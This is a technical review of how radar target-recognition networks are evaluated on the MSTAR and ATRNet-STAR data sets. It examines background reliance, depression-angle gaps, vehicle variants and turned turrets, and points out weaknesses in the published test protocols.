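Across eight networks, the clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the largest clutter share and also the highest accuracy on the test chips, 98.2%. The network with the smallest share scored 97.2%. Relying on the ground therefore does not lower accuracy on this test.

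These shares are better treated as rough indications, because a network trained only on complete chips may produce unusual outputs when noise replaces the vehicle or the grass, and the method counts that effect as part of the region's contribution. The figures of 33% and 27% have the same problem. But the experiments consistently show that networks trained on whole chips make substantial use of the background, even though they could do nearly as well without it.

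In Shaya's comparison, the two large networks, SARATR-X and ConvNeXt-Small, both score 99.1% on whole chips. With the central 96 by 96 pixels removed, SARATR-X scores 79.2%, six points more than ConvNeXt-Small. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that its earlier training on radar images may have made it better at modelling terrain. Someone choosing between the networks on the standard score would not see that SARATR-X can extract more information from the ground, which may stop being useful when the scene changes.

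Many researchers crop the chips to limit the influence of the background, but Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found sizes ranging from 64 by 64 to the full 128 by 128 pixels. On the larger version of the test, methods that used the full chip tended to score higher, while on the smaller version the size made little difference. The survey does not show whether the extra background caused the advantage, because each method was tuned for its own chip size. Shaya's remedy requires only two more training runs, one without the vehicle and one without the background, with both results reported next to the usual score.

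### Vehicles that are not in the centre

The standard test is also easier because the vehicle is always in the middle of the chip. A classifier that compares chips pixel by pixel depends on this, since the bright spots of an off-center vehicle would line up with dark ground in the stored example.

A neural network can learn to tolerate vehicles that are somewhat off-centre. Banas and colleagues teach this by shifting the training chips by a random number of pixels, and Shaya does the same, by up to eight pixels, in the masking experiments. Furukawa's network labels every pixel of a scene of any size, so it does not need a centred chip, but its score of 99.55% comes from the standard chips, where the vehicle is in the centre.

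## How far does accuracy fall when the depression angle changes?

The standard test lowers the radar's depression angle by two degrees, while MSTAR's extended angle tests raise it from 17° to 30° or 45°. Most of the methods that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf surveyed still classified about 99% of the chips correctly at 30°, but only about three-quarters at 45°, even though they had to distinguish just three types of vehicle. Shaya measured much larger losses on a newer data set with 40 types.

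### What moves in the image

At a depression angle ψ, a vehicle of height h casts a shadow h/tan ψ long, because a beam that just clears its top reaches the ground that far behind it. The top also appears h·tan ψ closer to the radar than it is, because its echo arrives at the same time as the echo from the ground there. This displacement is called layover. The table gives both distances for a vehicle 2.3 m tall, along with the change in layover from its value at 17°, measured in MSTAR's one-foot resolution cells.

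| Depression angle | Shadow length | Layover of the top | Change in layover from 17° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 8.6 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 cells |
| 17° | 7.5 m | 0.7 m | – |
| 30° | 4.0 m | 1.3 m | 2 cells |
| 45° | 2.3 m | 2.3 m | 5 cells |
| 60° | 1.3 m | 4.0 m | 11 cells |

At shallow angles, the shadow also magnifies differences in height. If one vehicle's roof is 20 cm higher than another's, its shadow is 65 cm longer at 17°, or about two resolution cells. At 45° it is only 20 cm longer, which is less than one cell. A steeper view therefore removes detail that could distinguish two vehicles. Heiligers and Huizing's network, which scored 77% from the shadow alone on the standard test, would have much less information to use.

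These distances apply to an image drawn to scale on the ground (ground range). In images that plot distance along the beam (slant range), the top moves by h·sin ψ, so going from 17° to 45° shifts it by about three cells instead of five. But the vehicle's image also shortens along the beam in proportion to cos ψ, so a 7 m hull pointing at the radar measures 6.7 m at 17° and 4.9 m at 45°.

The bright spots are less predictable. In the standard test, a bright spot formed by two scattering centres can vanish if they are 22 cm apart vertically. Between 17° and 30° a separation of 3.6 cm is enough, and between 17° and 45° only 1.8 cm, so nearly any such pair can change. Flat surfaces can also change in brightness. An armour plate that leans back by 30° faces the radar squarely at a depression angle of 30° and can produce a strong flash, but at 17° it reflects the beam elsewhere.

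The ground's brightness also changes with the depression angle. In a common approximation, the power that rough ground reflects per unit of area is proportional to sin ψ, which would make grass 1.7 times as bright at 30° as at 17°, and 2.4 times as bright at 45°. The ratio between the vehicle's brightness and the ground's is one of the background cues that networks learn in the standard test. Changing the angle alters both this cue and the vehicle's own appearance, so either can reduce accuracy.

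### The protocols at 30° and 45°

The full ten-class test can't be run at 30° or 45° because there are images of only four target types at those angles. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the serial numbers and image counts for the two usual tests. One trains on four classes at 17° and tests at 30°, and the other trains on three classes at 17° and tests at 15°, 30° and 45°.

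| Class | Serial number | Training, 17° | Test, 15° | Test, 30° | Test, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | B01 | 299 | 274 | 288 | 303 |
| BRDM2 | E-71 | 298 | 274 | 287 | 303 |
| ZSU23/4 | D08 | 299 | 274 | 288 | 303 |
| T72 (four-class test only) | A64 | 299 | – | 288 | – |

The four-class test has 1,151 chips at 30°. The three-class test has 863 chips at 30° and 909 at 45°. It leaves out the T72, although 45° images of a T72 (A64) exist. A score at 45° therefore measures how well a program recognises three particular vehicles.

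### Results on MSTAR

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf collected three-class test results for 18 methods published by 2020. The median accuracy was 98.7% at 30° and 74.4% at 45°. The survey's text gives means of 98.15% and 76.32%, but the methods it lists average 96.4% and 73.2%. Fifteen of the 18 methods scored between 69% and 78% at 45°. The best scored 91.72% and the worst scored 36.32%, which is little better than guessing among three classes.

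A high score at 30° did not predict a high score at 45°. The survey authors' method scored highest at 30°, with 99.61%, but its 70.87% at 45° was below the median. The method that led at 45° had scored 98.71% at 30°, almost exactly the median. Most methods scored between 97% and 99.6% at 30°, so that test had become about as poor at separating them as the standard test.

Most of the 18 methods used sparse representation, which rebuilds a test chip as a weighted sum of a few training chips and chooses the class whose chips rebuild it best. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf suggest that this smooths over local changes in brightness, and that methods based on scattering centres are unsuitable because the centres change so much with the angle. Their figures only weakly support the second point, since a scattering-centre method scored 72.12% at 45°, close to the rest. The comparison included only one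 convolutional network, which is too few to judge how such networks perform in general.

Later work with neural networks mostly used the four-class test at 30°. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports an overall accuracy of just over 94%, with 99.3% for the 2S1, 95.1% for the BRDM2 and 93.1% for the ZSU23/4. These figures imply about 89% for the T72, the lowest of the four.

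Accuracy at 30° can fall much further when training images are scarce. *Crucial Feature Capture and Discrimination for Limited Training Data SAR ATR* (2023) reports accuracies at 30° ranging from 48% to 85% for the ZSU23/4 and from 69% to 96% for the 2S1. A 99% score at 30° therefore depends on several hundred training views of each vehicle.

By 2025, methods could score close to 100% on the four-class test. Fu and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 20% of the training chips, and their method still scored 99.74% at 30°. With 40% mislabeled, it scored 98.87%. An ordinary network with no protection against wrong labels scored 91.37% and 88.20%, respectively.

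With the same 20% of wrong labels, the ordinary network scored 86.37% on the ten-class standard test, five points less than on the four-class test at 30°. Having fewer vehicles to choose from apparently helped it more than the extra 11 degrees of angle difference hurt. In the three-class test, Fu and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall as the angle difference grew, and fell faster when more labels were wrong.

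A stricter protocol trains one network on all ten types at 17°, so that it can give any of ten answers, and then tests it on a mixture of chips at 15°, 30° and 45° from the 2S1, BRDM2 and ZSU23/4. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this protocol to compare its design with other networks. The design's best result on the mixture was 71.7%. When trained on 90% of the available chips, its convolutional version scored 97.9% on the ten types at 15° but 71.1% on the mixture. A dozen small general-purpose networks scored between 31% and 65% on the mixture.

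Just over a quarter of the chips in the mixture are at 15°, which raises the overall accuracy of all these networks. If the convolutional version classified 98% of those chips correctly, it must have classified about 61% of the steeper ones correctly to reach 71.1% overall. The weakest network, GhostNetV3, scored 92.7% at 15° and 30.6% on the mixture. By the same calculation, it recognised fewer than one in ten of the steeper chips, which is no better than guessing.

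Training on more images from one depression angle evidently doesn't improve a network's accuracy much at another. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of 17° chips used for training from 10% to 90%, their convolutional network's accuracy rose by almost ten points at 15° but only six on the mixture. GhostNetV3 was less accurate on the mixture with 90% of the chips than with 30%.

Yang and colleagues also give their network the depression angle as an input, since a radar always has this information. Removing the input lowered accuracy from 88.37% to 87.98%. The 88.37% is the network's score at 15° with 10% of the training chips, so the comparison doesn't show how much the input helps at 30° or 45°, where it ought to matter most.

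### What else changes along with the angle

An angle test is easiest to interpret if the vehicle, its parts and its surroundings stay the same. The 2S1, BRDM2 and ZSU23/4 have the same serial numbers in training and test. But the only T72 with images at 30° and 45° is A64, which is in neither version of the standard training set.

Some researchers deal with this by adding A64 to the training data. Fu and colleagues train on its 17° chips, as do Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *LDSF*. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) also states that its four vehicles at 30° have the same serial numbers as in training. Other descriptions are ambiguous. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) describes its training set as the four classes' images from the standard condition, and also as the same targets at 17°. Both descriptions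 can be true of the T72 only if the researchers extended the usual standard set.

When a program is trained on T72 number 132 and tested on A64, the vehicle changes as well as the depression angle. The parts on the vehicle may also differ, since Xiong and colleagues use A64 in a separate test as a configuration variant of the T72. If the program does poorly on the T72 at 30°, the angle may not be the main reason.

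The mixed protocol probably also includes articulated vehicles, which have turned turrets or open hatches. It has 420 BRDM2 chips at 30° and 423 at 45°, while the usual test has 287 and 303. It also has over 100 extra ZSU23/4 chips at each angle, but no extra 2S1 chips. In the public data, the BRDM2 and the ZSU23/4 have images with moved parts at the steep angles, and the 2S1 does not. The extra chips may therefore be these images, in which case part of the fall to about 71% comes from the moved parts.

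It is harder to check whether the scene changed, because the tables that define these tests list the type, serial number, angle and number of chips, but not the site. All the 30° and 45° chips come from the second MSTAR collection, in Florida. If a vehicle's 17° chips come from the same field in the same week, the ground differs mainly because the radar sees it from a steeper angle. If they come from another site, the soil and vegetation differ as well.

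### Angle gaps with a fixed number of training images

MSTAR has one training angle and a few test angles, too few to show how accuracy depends on the choice of training angles. Shaya examined this with ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types imaged at 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°.

Four angles can form 14 training sets if each set contains at least one angle and leaves out at least one. Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small on each set and tested it at every angle the set left out, which gives 28 combinations. Every training set had 230 chips per class, divided equally among its angles. Without this limit, sets with more angles would also have more images, and a higher score could come from either the extra angles or the extra images. The limit was nearly as high as possible, because the smallest group, one class at 15°, had only 236 chips. Each result is an average over three training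 runs, which differed little.

Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° away and 26% at 45° away. Guessing among 40 classes would give 2.5%. When the training set had a single angle, accuracy at that angle was 83% to 89%. The following table shows the results for these single-angle sets, with figures in brackets for chips at the training angle that were left out of training.

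| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | (88.0%) | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | (87.8%) | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | (89.2%) | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | (82.8%) |

Accuracy depends on where the gap between training and test depression angles falls, as well as on its size. Shaya concludes that the gap to the nearest training angle largely sets the accuracy, which holds for the averages, but individual results vary widely. Across all the training sets, accuracy at a 15° gap ranges from 36.7% to 72.5%, a wider spread than the difference between the averages at 15° and 45°. A network trained at 45° is more accurate at 15°, which is 30° away, than at 60°, which is 15° away.

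Recognition transfers worst to steep depression angles. Shaya suggests, without having tested it, that this is because the shadow, layover and main scattering centres all change fastest there. That can't be right for the shadow, which for a vehicle 2.3 m tall shortens by 4.6 m between 15° and 30° but by only 1 m between 45° and 60°. Layover does fit the explanation, because the experiment used ground-range images, in which the top of the same vehicle moves 0.7 m between 15° and 30° and 1.7 m between 45° and 60°. Ground-range resolution also becomes coarser in proportion to 1/cos ψ, so at 60° the smallest separation the radar can show on the ground is twice that along the beam. This may be why accuracy was lowest at 60° even when the network had trained there.

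Adding training angles did not improve accuracy at a test angle that was still missing from the training set. At a 15° gap, average accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Having training angles on both sides of the test angle didn't help much either. For a test at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0%, and training at 30° and 60° gave 71.3%. Training at 15° and 30° gave only 63.9%, since half of the chips came from 15°, a less useful angle.

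A system that must work across the whole range of depression angles is more accurate on average when its reference images cover several angles, even if the total number of images is fixed. The comparisons above measure accuracy only at angles missing from the library, and adding angles leaves fewer of those. Suppose a system meets all four angles equally often, and accuracy on the chips held back at the training angles stands in for accuracy at those angles. The best single-angle set (45°) then averages about 62%, the best pair (30° and 60°) 70%, and the best set of three (15°, 45° and 60°) 72%.

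The training set is also small for such varied data. Its 230 chips per class cover several scenes, two radar bands and several polarisations (orientations of the radar wave), whereas MSTAR has 299 chips of one 2S1 from one radar at a single angle. Shaya notes that adding angles might help if there were many more images at every angle, but the experiment did not test this. The drop from 55% to 22% for a network trained at 15° is therefore a poor guide to how an MSTAR classifier with plenty of training images would perform.

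The first part of the fall, from over 80% to 57%, may also have more than one cause. The chips held back for testing at a training angle come from the same pool as the training chips, so some probably have near-duplicates in training, taken from a neighbouring aspect angle, while chips at a new depression angle have none. The background could also contribute, because Shaya showed in the same study that networks can identify many of these vehicles from the background alone. Shaya did not repeat the angle experiment with the vehicle or the background removed. The depression angles in the data set are 15 degrees apart, so it cannot show whether accuracy falls gradually over the first few degrees or stays high and then drops.

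### When the library covers only some vehicles

In all the experiments above, either every vehicle had training images at the test angle or none did. A real reference library is more likely to have images of some vehicles at a given angle and not of others. Shaya found that adding images at the missing angle for only some vehicles makes recognition worse for the vehicles that still lack them.

Shaya trained networks on chips from two depression angles, A and B, and tested them only at B. Ten of the 40 classes had 230 training chips at A and none at B, while the other 30 had 115 at each angle. Shaya ran this four times, leaving out a different ten classes at B each time so that every class was left out once, and compared the results with those of networks trained only at A.

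| Angle A, angle B | Missing classes, if all 40 lack B | Missing classes, if only 10 lack B | The 30 other classes at B | Missing-class chips given one of the 30 other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30°, 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15°, 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15°, 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

At a 15° gap the effect is small. At a 45° gap, adding images of 30 other vehicles at 60° lowers accuracy on the ten missing classes at that angle from 22.4% to 9.0%, even though the network has as many images of those ten as before. For one group of ten, accuracy was only 2.7%.

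Shaya suggests that the network learns to treat the look of the angle as a clue to the class. Bayes' rule shows why it would. Let y be the class, a the depression angle and v everything else about the chip. Then

p(y | v, a) ∝ p(v | y, a) · p(a | y) · p(y).

For a missing class, the training data contain no chips at angle B, so p(a = B | y) is zero. A network that fits its training data well will learn that a chip with short shadows and strong layover never belongs to one of those ten classes, which is true in the training set but not in the test set. At a 15° gap the two angles look more alike, so a chip's appearance gives the network less evidence against the missing classes.

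The errors match this explanation more closely than Shaya's comparison suggests. Shaya compares the 89.5% in the last row with the 75% expected from uniform guessing, but the 89.5% is a share of all missing-class chips, including the 9.0% that the network got right. Among the wrong answers alone, 98% were one of the 30 classes with images at 60°, compared with the 77% expected if wrong answers were random.

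An overall score would hide the problem. If all 40 types were equally common at 60°, the partly filled library would raise total accuracy from 22% to about 54%, because the 30 covered types do much better. A library built from all the public MSTAR images would have the same weakness, since it would cover only four of the ten types at 30° and 45°.

The evidence comes from one network, one way of dividing the classes and three pairs of angles. The effect also varied considerably depending on which classes were missing. At the 30° gap, accuracy on the missing classes ranged from 18.5% to 40.5%, so for some groups the partial library barely lowered accuracy. The experiment recorded which class the network chose but not its score for that choice, so the results can't confirm Shaya's description of the errors as confident identifications. The network also had no way to answer "unknown".

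### Can a system detect that the angle is unfamiliar?

A system could withhold its answer if its network's internal calculations showed that an image was unlike the training data. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on radar images in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained 50 copies of one network, which differed only in their random starting weights, on simulated images of ten MSTAR target types at depression angles near 15°, with heavy random noise added. The test images included 114 real MSTAR chips of two types at about 30°.

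The network reduces each chip to 256 numbers just before it gives an answer. Rainey and colleagues measured how far these numbers were from those of the nearest chip in a reference set of noisy simulated images. They called a chip an outlier if this distance exceeded a threshold chosen to flag about 1% of images like those in the reference set.

For the four networks examined closely, this method flagged 82% to 96% of the chips at 30°. It also flagged 16% to 32% of real chips at the familiar angles, so it responded to both the steeper angle and the difference between real and simulated images.

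But the flags did not show whether the answers were wrong. Of the four networks, the one with the most chips flagged at 30° (96%) was also the most accurate at that angle (81%). Another had 88% flagged and got only 26% right. Across all 50 networks, accuracy at 30° had almost no correlation (0.02) with the share of chips that escaped flagging. The method also flagged between 48% and 92% of simulated images without added noise, although the networks identified more than 90% of them correctly.

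At the steeper angle of 30°, the 50 networks' accuracy ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%, with a mean of 53.9%, while on real chips near the training angles it ranged only from 69.9% to 86.5%. Some of the spread at 30° is due to the small sample of 114 chips of two types. Even so, testing a single network only near 15° would give little idea of how it would do at 30°. The networks were trained on simulated images, so the result may not hold for networks trained on real ones.

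Depression angle allows a simpler check, because the angle of each new image is known. Shaya proposes comparing that angle with the nearest one in the library for each candidate vehicle and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The check has to cover every plausible candidate, not just the class the network chose, because in the partial-library experiment the chosen class nearly always had images at the right angle and the true class did not. A single limit in degrees would also be crude, since a 15° gap left accuracy at 71% between 30° and 45° but at 42% between 45° and 60°. A limit based on measured accuracy for each pair of angles would account for that difference, but someone would have to collect the images needed to measure that accuracy.

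## What happens when the test vehicle is a different version or configuration?

The depression angle of a radar image is known, but the tank's production run and whether it carries fuel drums usually are not. In MSTAR's variant tests, a program trained on one T72 has to recognise others. The first deep networks did this about 99% of the time, nearly as well as they recognised vehicles from their training set. Older methods lost 12 to 20 percentage points of accuracy on unfamiliar T72s, and recent networks trained with some wrong labels made many more mistakes.

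### Why two T72s can look different

Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, list removable parts, such as fuel tanks, as one reason a vehicle's radar image varies. They also note that the individual BMP2s and T72s in MSTAR differ slightly in equipment, such as side skirts.

A fuel drum mounted across the back of a tank can change some chips a great deal and others hardly at all, depending on where the radar is. A 200-litre drum is about 58 cm across and 88 cm long, so it can make the vehicle about two resolution cells longer in the image. Its curved side reflects strongly towards a radar directly behind the tank, but by the formula for a flat panel, this echo drops to zero once the tank turns by about one degree (sin δ = λ/2L = 0.017). The drum and the hull plate next to it may also form a corner that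 reflects over a wider range of directions. From the front, the turret and hull can hide the drum completely.

A side skirt can remove bright spots because it covers the many small corners formed by the wheels, tracks and hull. The skirt is a flat plate, which returns a strong echo only when the radar faces it squarely. Reactive armour tends to add bright spots because its blocks have many edges and gaps. Even a dent from wear can make two neighbouring echoes cancel if it is 7.5 mm deep.

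A configuration variant is the same model with parts added, removed or moved, such as drums or skirts. A version variant is a different build of the model, for example a T72 with thicker turret armour. A crew can change a tank's configuration in the field, but not its version.

### Which vehicles train and which are held out

Many papers use two tests from Chen and colleagues' 2016 paper on A-ConvNets. *AConvNet pytorch*, a public reimplementation of that network, lists the vehicles and chip counts. Both tests train on the same 996 chips at 17°: 233 of BMP2 number 9563, 298 of BRDM2 number E-71, 233 of BTR70 number C71 and 232 of T72 number 132. The test chips come from other BMP2s and T72s, at 15° and 17°.

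| Held-out vehicle | Chips in the configuration test | Chips in the version test |
|---|---|---|
| T72 S7 | 419 | – |
| T72 A32 | 572 | – |
| T72 A62 | 573 | – |
| T72 A63 | 573 | – |
| T72 A64 | 573 | – |
| T72 812 | – | 426 |
| T72 A04 | – | 573 |
| T72 A05 | – | 573 |
| T72 A07 | – | 573 |
| T72 A10 | – | 567 |
| BMP2 9566 | – | 428 |
| BMP2 C21 | – | 429 |
| Total | 2,710 | 3,569 |

The names of the two tests are misleading. Wise and colleagues, who labelled the vehicles in the public release, count all eight T72s with an A number as version variants, but four of them are in the configuration test. T72 number 812 is in the version test, although it differs from number 132 at least in its fuel drums. Comparing a network's scores on the two tests therefore doesn't show whether added parts or a different build causes more recognition errors.

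Other papers swap the names. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* and *SAR Target Image Generation Method Using Azimuth-Controllable Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) both call the test with two BMP2s and five T72s the configuration test. The text of *Crucial Feature Capture and Discrimination for Limited Training Data SAR ATR* does the same, but its configuration results include A32 and A62, as in Chen and colleagues' configuration test. The numbered labels are no more reliable. "EOC-2" means a change of version in *EMC2A-Net* (2022), but Fu and colleagues use it for the test at 30°. The serial numbers are the only safe way to tell which test a paper ran.

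Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list another common version test, which uses only 15° chips. The program trains on one BMP2, one T72, a BTR60 and a T62. The test adds two more BMP2s and two more T72s but reuses the BTR60 and the T62 from training. By the survey's counts, these two supply 468 of the 1,246 test chips, so more than a third of the score comes from familiar vehicles. However, unlike Chen and colleagues' tests, this one includes the T62 among the possible answers, so a program can mistake a T72 for a T62, which is also a tank.

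*New SAR target recognition based on YOLO* includes a "T-72 variants" test with nearly the opposite goal. The program trains on all eight T72s with an A number at 17°, then has to identify which of the eight appears in each of 2,188 chips at 15°. To do this, it has to detect the differences that a program in the other tests should ignore.

### How the older methods did

Researchers knew about the problem before the public release. *Class separability assessments and MSE algorithm robustness* (Worrell, Parker and Bryant, 1997) summarises earlier work in which a classifier was trained on some variants and tested on others. Some vehicles varied strongly within their class, which made recognition difficult. Mixture templates improved both classification and the estimate of which way the vehicle was facing.

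A mixture template combines images of several variants. Suppose one T72 has a bright spot of strength a that another T72 lacks. A template made from the first tank matches that tank perfectly at this spot but adds a² to the squared error for the second. Averaging the two tanks gives the spot strength a/2, which adds a²/4 to the error for each. The worst error is a quarter as large, which may be enough to keep both tanks closer to the T72 template than to the BMP2's. However, the averaged template fits each T72 less exactly than a template made from that tank alone, so other vehicles may come closer to matching it.

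Worrell and colleagues found that normalising the images and separating the vehicle from the ground also made this kind of classifier more robust. But when it misidentified a vehicle, the error surfaces were similar in position and strength. They concluded that finer distinctions might need better features or a way to refine the match.

Variants were still difficult for the methods that came just before deep networks. In *Discriminative models for robust image classification*, Umamahesh Srinivas compares five of them, including a correlation filter, a support vector machine and a new method based on graphs. On the standard ten-class test, they recognised 93% to 96% of the T72 chips. On four T72s absent from the training set (A32, A62, A63 and A64), their averages ranged from 76% to 84%, even though they had only four classes to choose from and had trained on three T72s rather than one. The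 test included a fifth tank, S7, but Srinivas also lists it among the training vehicles, so its results don't show how the methods handle an unfamiliar T72.

Accuracy also varied between the four new tanks. The best method, Srinivas's own, averaged 84%, ranging from 79% on the hardest tank to 89% on the easiest. For estimating how the method would do on T72s in general, the sample size is four tanks. The standard deviation between them is 4.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±7.6 points around the average, and more chips of the same four tanks would hardly narrow it. Treating the 2,291 chips as independent trials would give an interval of about ±1.5 points, but that leaves out the variation between tanks.

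### Deep networks reach 99%

A-ConvNets scored 98.93% on the configuration test (29 errors in 2,710 chips) and 98.60% on the version test (50 errors in 3,569), compared with 99.13% on the standard test. The network had trained on a single T72, and its results were a large improvement over those of the methods that Srinivas compared.

The reimplementation in *AConvNet pytorch* scored 99.41% on the configuration test and 97.17% on the version test. It made about half as many errors as the original on the configuration test (16) and about twice as many on the version test (101). As on the standard test, differences of about a point between published methods may come from details of training. For example, *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* reports 98.36% on what it calls configuration variants, but its test set matches Chen and colleagues' version test, on which their network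 scored 98.60%, a difference of about nine chips.

These scores depend on plentiful training images. *Crucial Feature Capture and Discrimination for Limited Training Data SAR ATR* reports accuracies from 58.7% to 87.2% for A32 and from 69.1% to 88.5% for A62 when training data is limited. Missing views of the training vehicles seem to be part of the problem. *SAR Target Image Generation Method Using Azimuth-Controllable Generative Adversarial Network* describes a network that fills gaps in aspect angle by generating an image between two neighbouring views. Adding these images raised accuracy on the paper's version test by two to four points, although they contained no new vehicles.

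### Why the scores stay close to the standard test

The variant tests change the vehicle but keep most other conditions the same. The same radar took all the images, at the same resolution and in open grassland. Just over half of the test chips were taken at 17°, the training angle, whereas the standard test uses an angle two degrees different. A different T72 also has roughly the same hull, turret and shadow, and its drums may be out of sight.

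The choice of vehicles also makes the tests easier. A program can mistake a T72 only for a BMP2, a BRDM2 or a BTR70, none of which is a tank. The tests leave out the other six classes of the ten-class version, including the T62, which is a tank like the T72.

More seriously, every chip in the configuration test shows a T72, so a program that always answered "T72" would score 100%. A network that does well on the standard test can clearly tell the classes apart, but if it leans slightly towards "T72" in doubtful cases, that can raise its score on this test and can't lower it. To detect such a leaning, the test would also need chips of the BMP2, BRDM2 and BTR70, so that calling one of them a T72 would count as an error. The version test is better because it includes two BMP2s, but always answering "T72" would still score 76%.

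### What a high score does establish

Despite these weaknesses, the variant tests provide evidence that the standard test can't provide. A network that scores about 99% on ten other T72s after training on number 132 must have learned something the tanks share, not just the peculiarities of one tank. The evidence for the BMP2 is thinner because the tests include only two new vehicles of that type, and they include none for the other eight types.

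The tests also make it less likely that the network succeeded mainly by recognising the ground. On the standard test, Shaya's network could classify 73% of the chips with the vehicle removed, because each vehicle stood on the same ground in training and test. The variant tests partly remove this match between vehicle and ground. According to the folder names in *AConvNet pytorch*, the eight T72s with an A number come from the second MSTAR collection, in Florida. The training images of T72 number 132 come from the first collection, in Alabama, as do those of the BMP2 and the BTR70. The BRDM2 is the only training vehicle from Florida.

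If the ground at the two sites looks different on radar, a network that relied on the ground would tend to classify the Florida T72s as BRDM2s. These tanks make up 85% of the chips in the configuration test, so the network could not have reached 99% by relying on those differences. This doesn't rule out every background cue, because some, such as the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's, might be similar at both sites.

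### A T72 taken for a BMP2

Fu and colleagues also ran the version test with wrong training labels, this time on 30% of the chips, to imitate human labeling mistakes. An ordinary network then scored 58.2%, less than it would have scored by labeling every test chip "T72". Their own method, which is meant to find and correct wrong labels, scored 81.6%.

They published every answer in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true vehicle and a column for each possible answer. The rows below show one T72 and the totals for each class, all from the ordinary network.

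| True vehicle | Called BMP2 | Called BRDM2 | Called BTR70 | Called T72 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T72 A04 | 159 | 73 | 50 | 291 | 573 |
| All five T72s | 672 | 332 | 164 | 1,544 | 2,712 |
| Both BMP2s | 534 | 75 | 68 | 180 | 857 |

Each row shows how often the network recognises a vehicle. It correctly classified 291 of the 573 chips of A04 (51%) as T72s and misclassified 159 (28%) as BMP2s. Across all five T72s, it was right 57% of the time.

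The columns show how far a user can trust an answer. Across the rows for the two classes, the network answered "BMP2" 1,206 times, and 672 of those chips (56%) actually showed a T72. This share is high partly because the test has about three times as many T72 chips as BMP2 chips. With equal numbers of each and the same error rates, 28% of the "BMP2" answers would be wrong. Either figure could be higher if the test included BRDM2s and BTR70s, since the network might also call some of those BMP2s.

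The matrix also gives a rough check on the role of the ground. The ordinary network misclassified 13% of the Florida T72 chips as BRDM2s, compared with 8% for T72 number 812, which was imaged in Alabama. For Fu and colleagues' method, the figures were 4.5% and 0.5%. This would be expected if the Florida ground made both networks more likely to choose BRDM2. But they made the same error on 11% and 4%, respectively, of the chips of BMP2 number C21, which was also imaged in Alabama, so differences between the vehicles could also explain the pattern.

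It's not clear how much of the drop from about 99% comes from the unfamiliar vehicles, because Fu and colleagues don't report a version test with correct labels. Wrong labels alone don't seem to explain the drop. With 40% of the labels wrong, their method still scored above 98% on both the standard test and the four-class test at 30°, where the training set is only slightly larger. New vehicles apparently lowered accuracy more than a 13-degree change of angle did, at least when the labels were unreliable. However, the two four-class tests use different vehicles, and those in the 30° test (the 2S1, BRDM2, T72 and ZSU23/4) may be easier to tell apart.

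### Training on a generic model of each vehicle

Camus and colleagues trained networks without any images of the MSTAR vehicles. They took one ready-made 3D model per class from the internet, gave its surfaces generic materials and simulated 21,600 radar images. Unlike in earlier studies, they didn't adjust the models to match the test vehicles. Every MSTAR vehicle was therefore a variant the networks had not seen, even for the eight types with only one vehicle in the public data.

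The networks recognised 86% of the 3,203 chips in the larger version of the standard test. Camus and colleagues reached this figure by randomly varying the resolution, clutter, noise and vehicle position during training, and averaging the predictions of five networks. They then simulated each view with 30 different ground surfaces, because the ground's roughness changes the part of the echo that bounces between the ground and the vehicle. Training on all 648,000 images raised accuracy to 87%.

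This is a harder test of variants than Chen and colleagues' because it covers all ten types and lets the classifier choose any of the ten. Camus and colleagues also consider it closer to operational use, where the vehicles may differ considerably from the models used in training. But the simulation has its own errors, such as omitting effects that build up as the radar moves past the target, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these errors from those of the differences between the vehicles.

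## How are turned turrets and partly hidden vehicles tested?

The public MSTAR data include some images of vehicles with moved parts but none of partly hidden vehicles. Researchers have therefore tested turned turrets on a few real vehicles and studied occlusion mostly by deleting parts of ordinary images.

### Two vehicles with turned turrets

*Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images* (Jones and Bhanu, 2001) uses two of the three vehicles that have articulated images, T72 number A64 and ZSU23/4 number D08. The reference library holds images of both vehicles with their turrets straight, and the test images show the same vehicles with their turrets turned 315° counter-clockwise, which is 45° to the right. All the images were taken at a depression angle of 30°. Because almost nothing but the turret changes between library and test, the cause of any errors is clearer than in the variant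 tests, but the test covers only one turned position.

When the turret turns 45°, a fitting 1.5 m from its axis moves 2 × 1.5 × sin 22.5° = 1.15 m, or nearly four resolution cells. A gun muzzle 6 m from the axis moves 4.6 m. The hull does not move, but the turret may now block some hull fittings and expose others.

Jones and Bhanu measured how much of the image stays the same when the turret turns. They compared the 40 strongest scattering centres with the turret straight and turned, with the hull facing the same direction. They shifted one image over the other until as many centres as possible coincided. On average, 16.5% of the centres fell on exactly the same pixel, and 56.5% matched to within one pixel in any direction.

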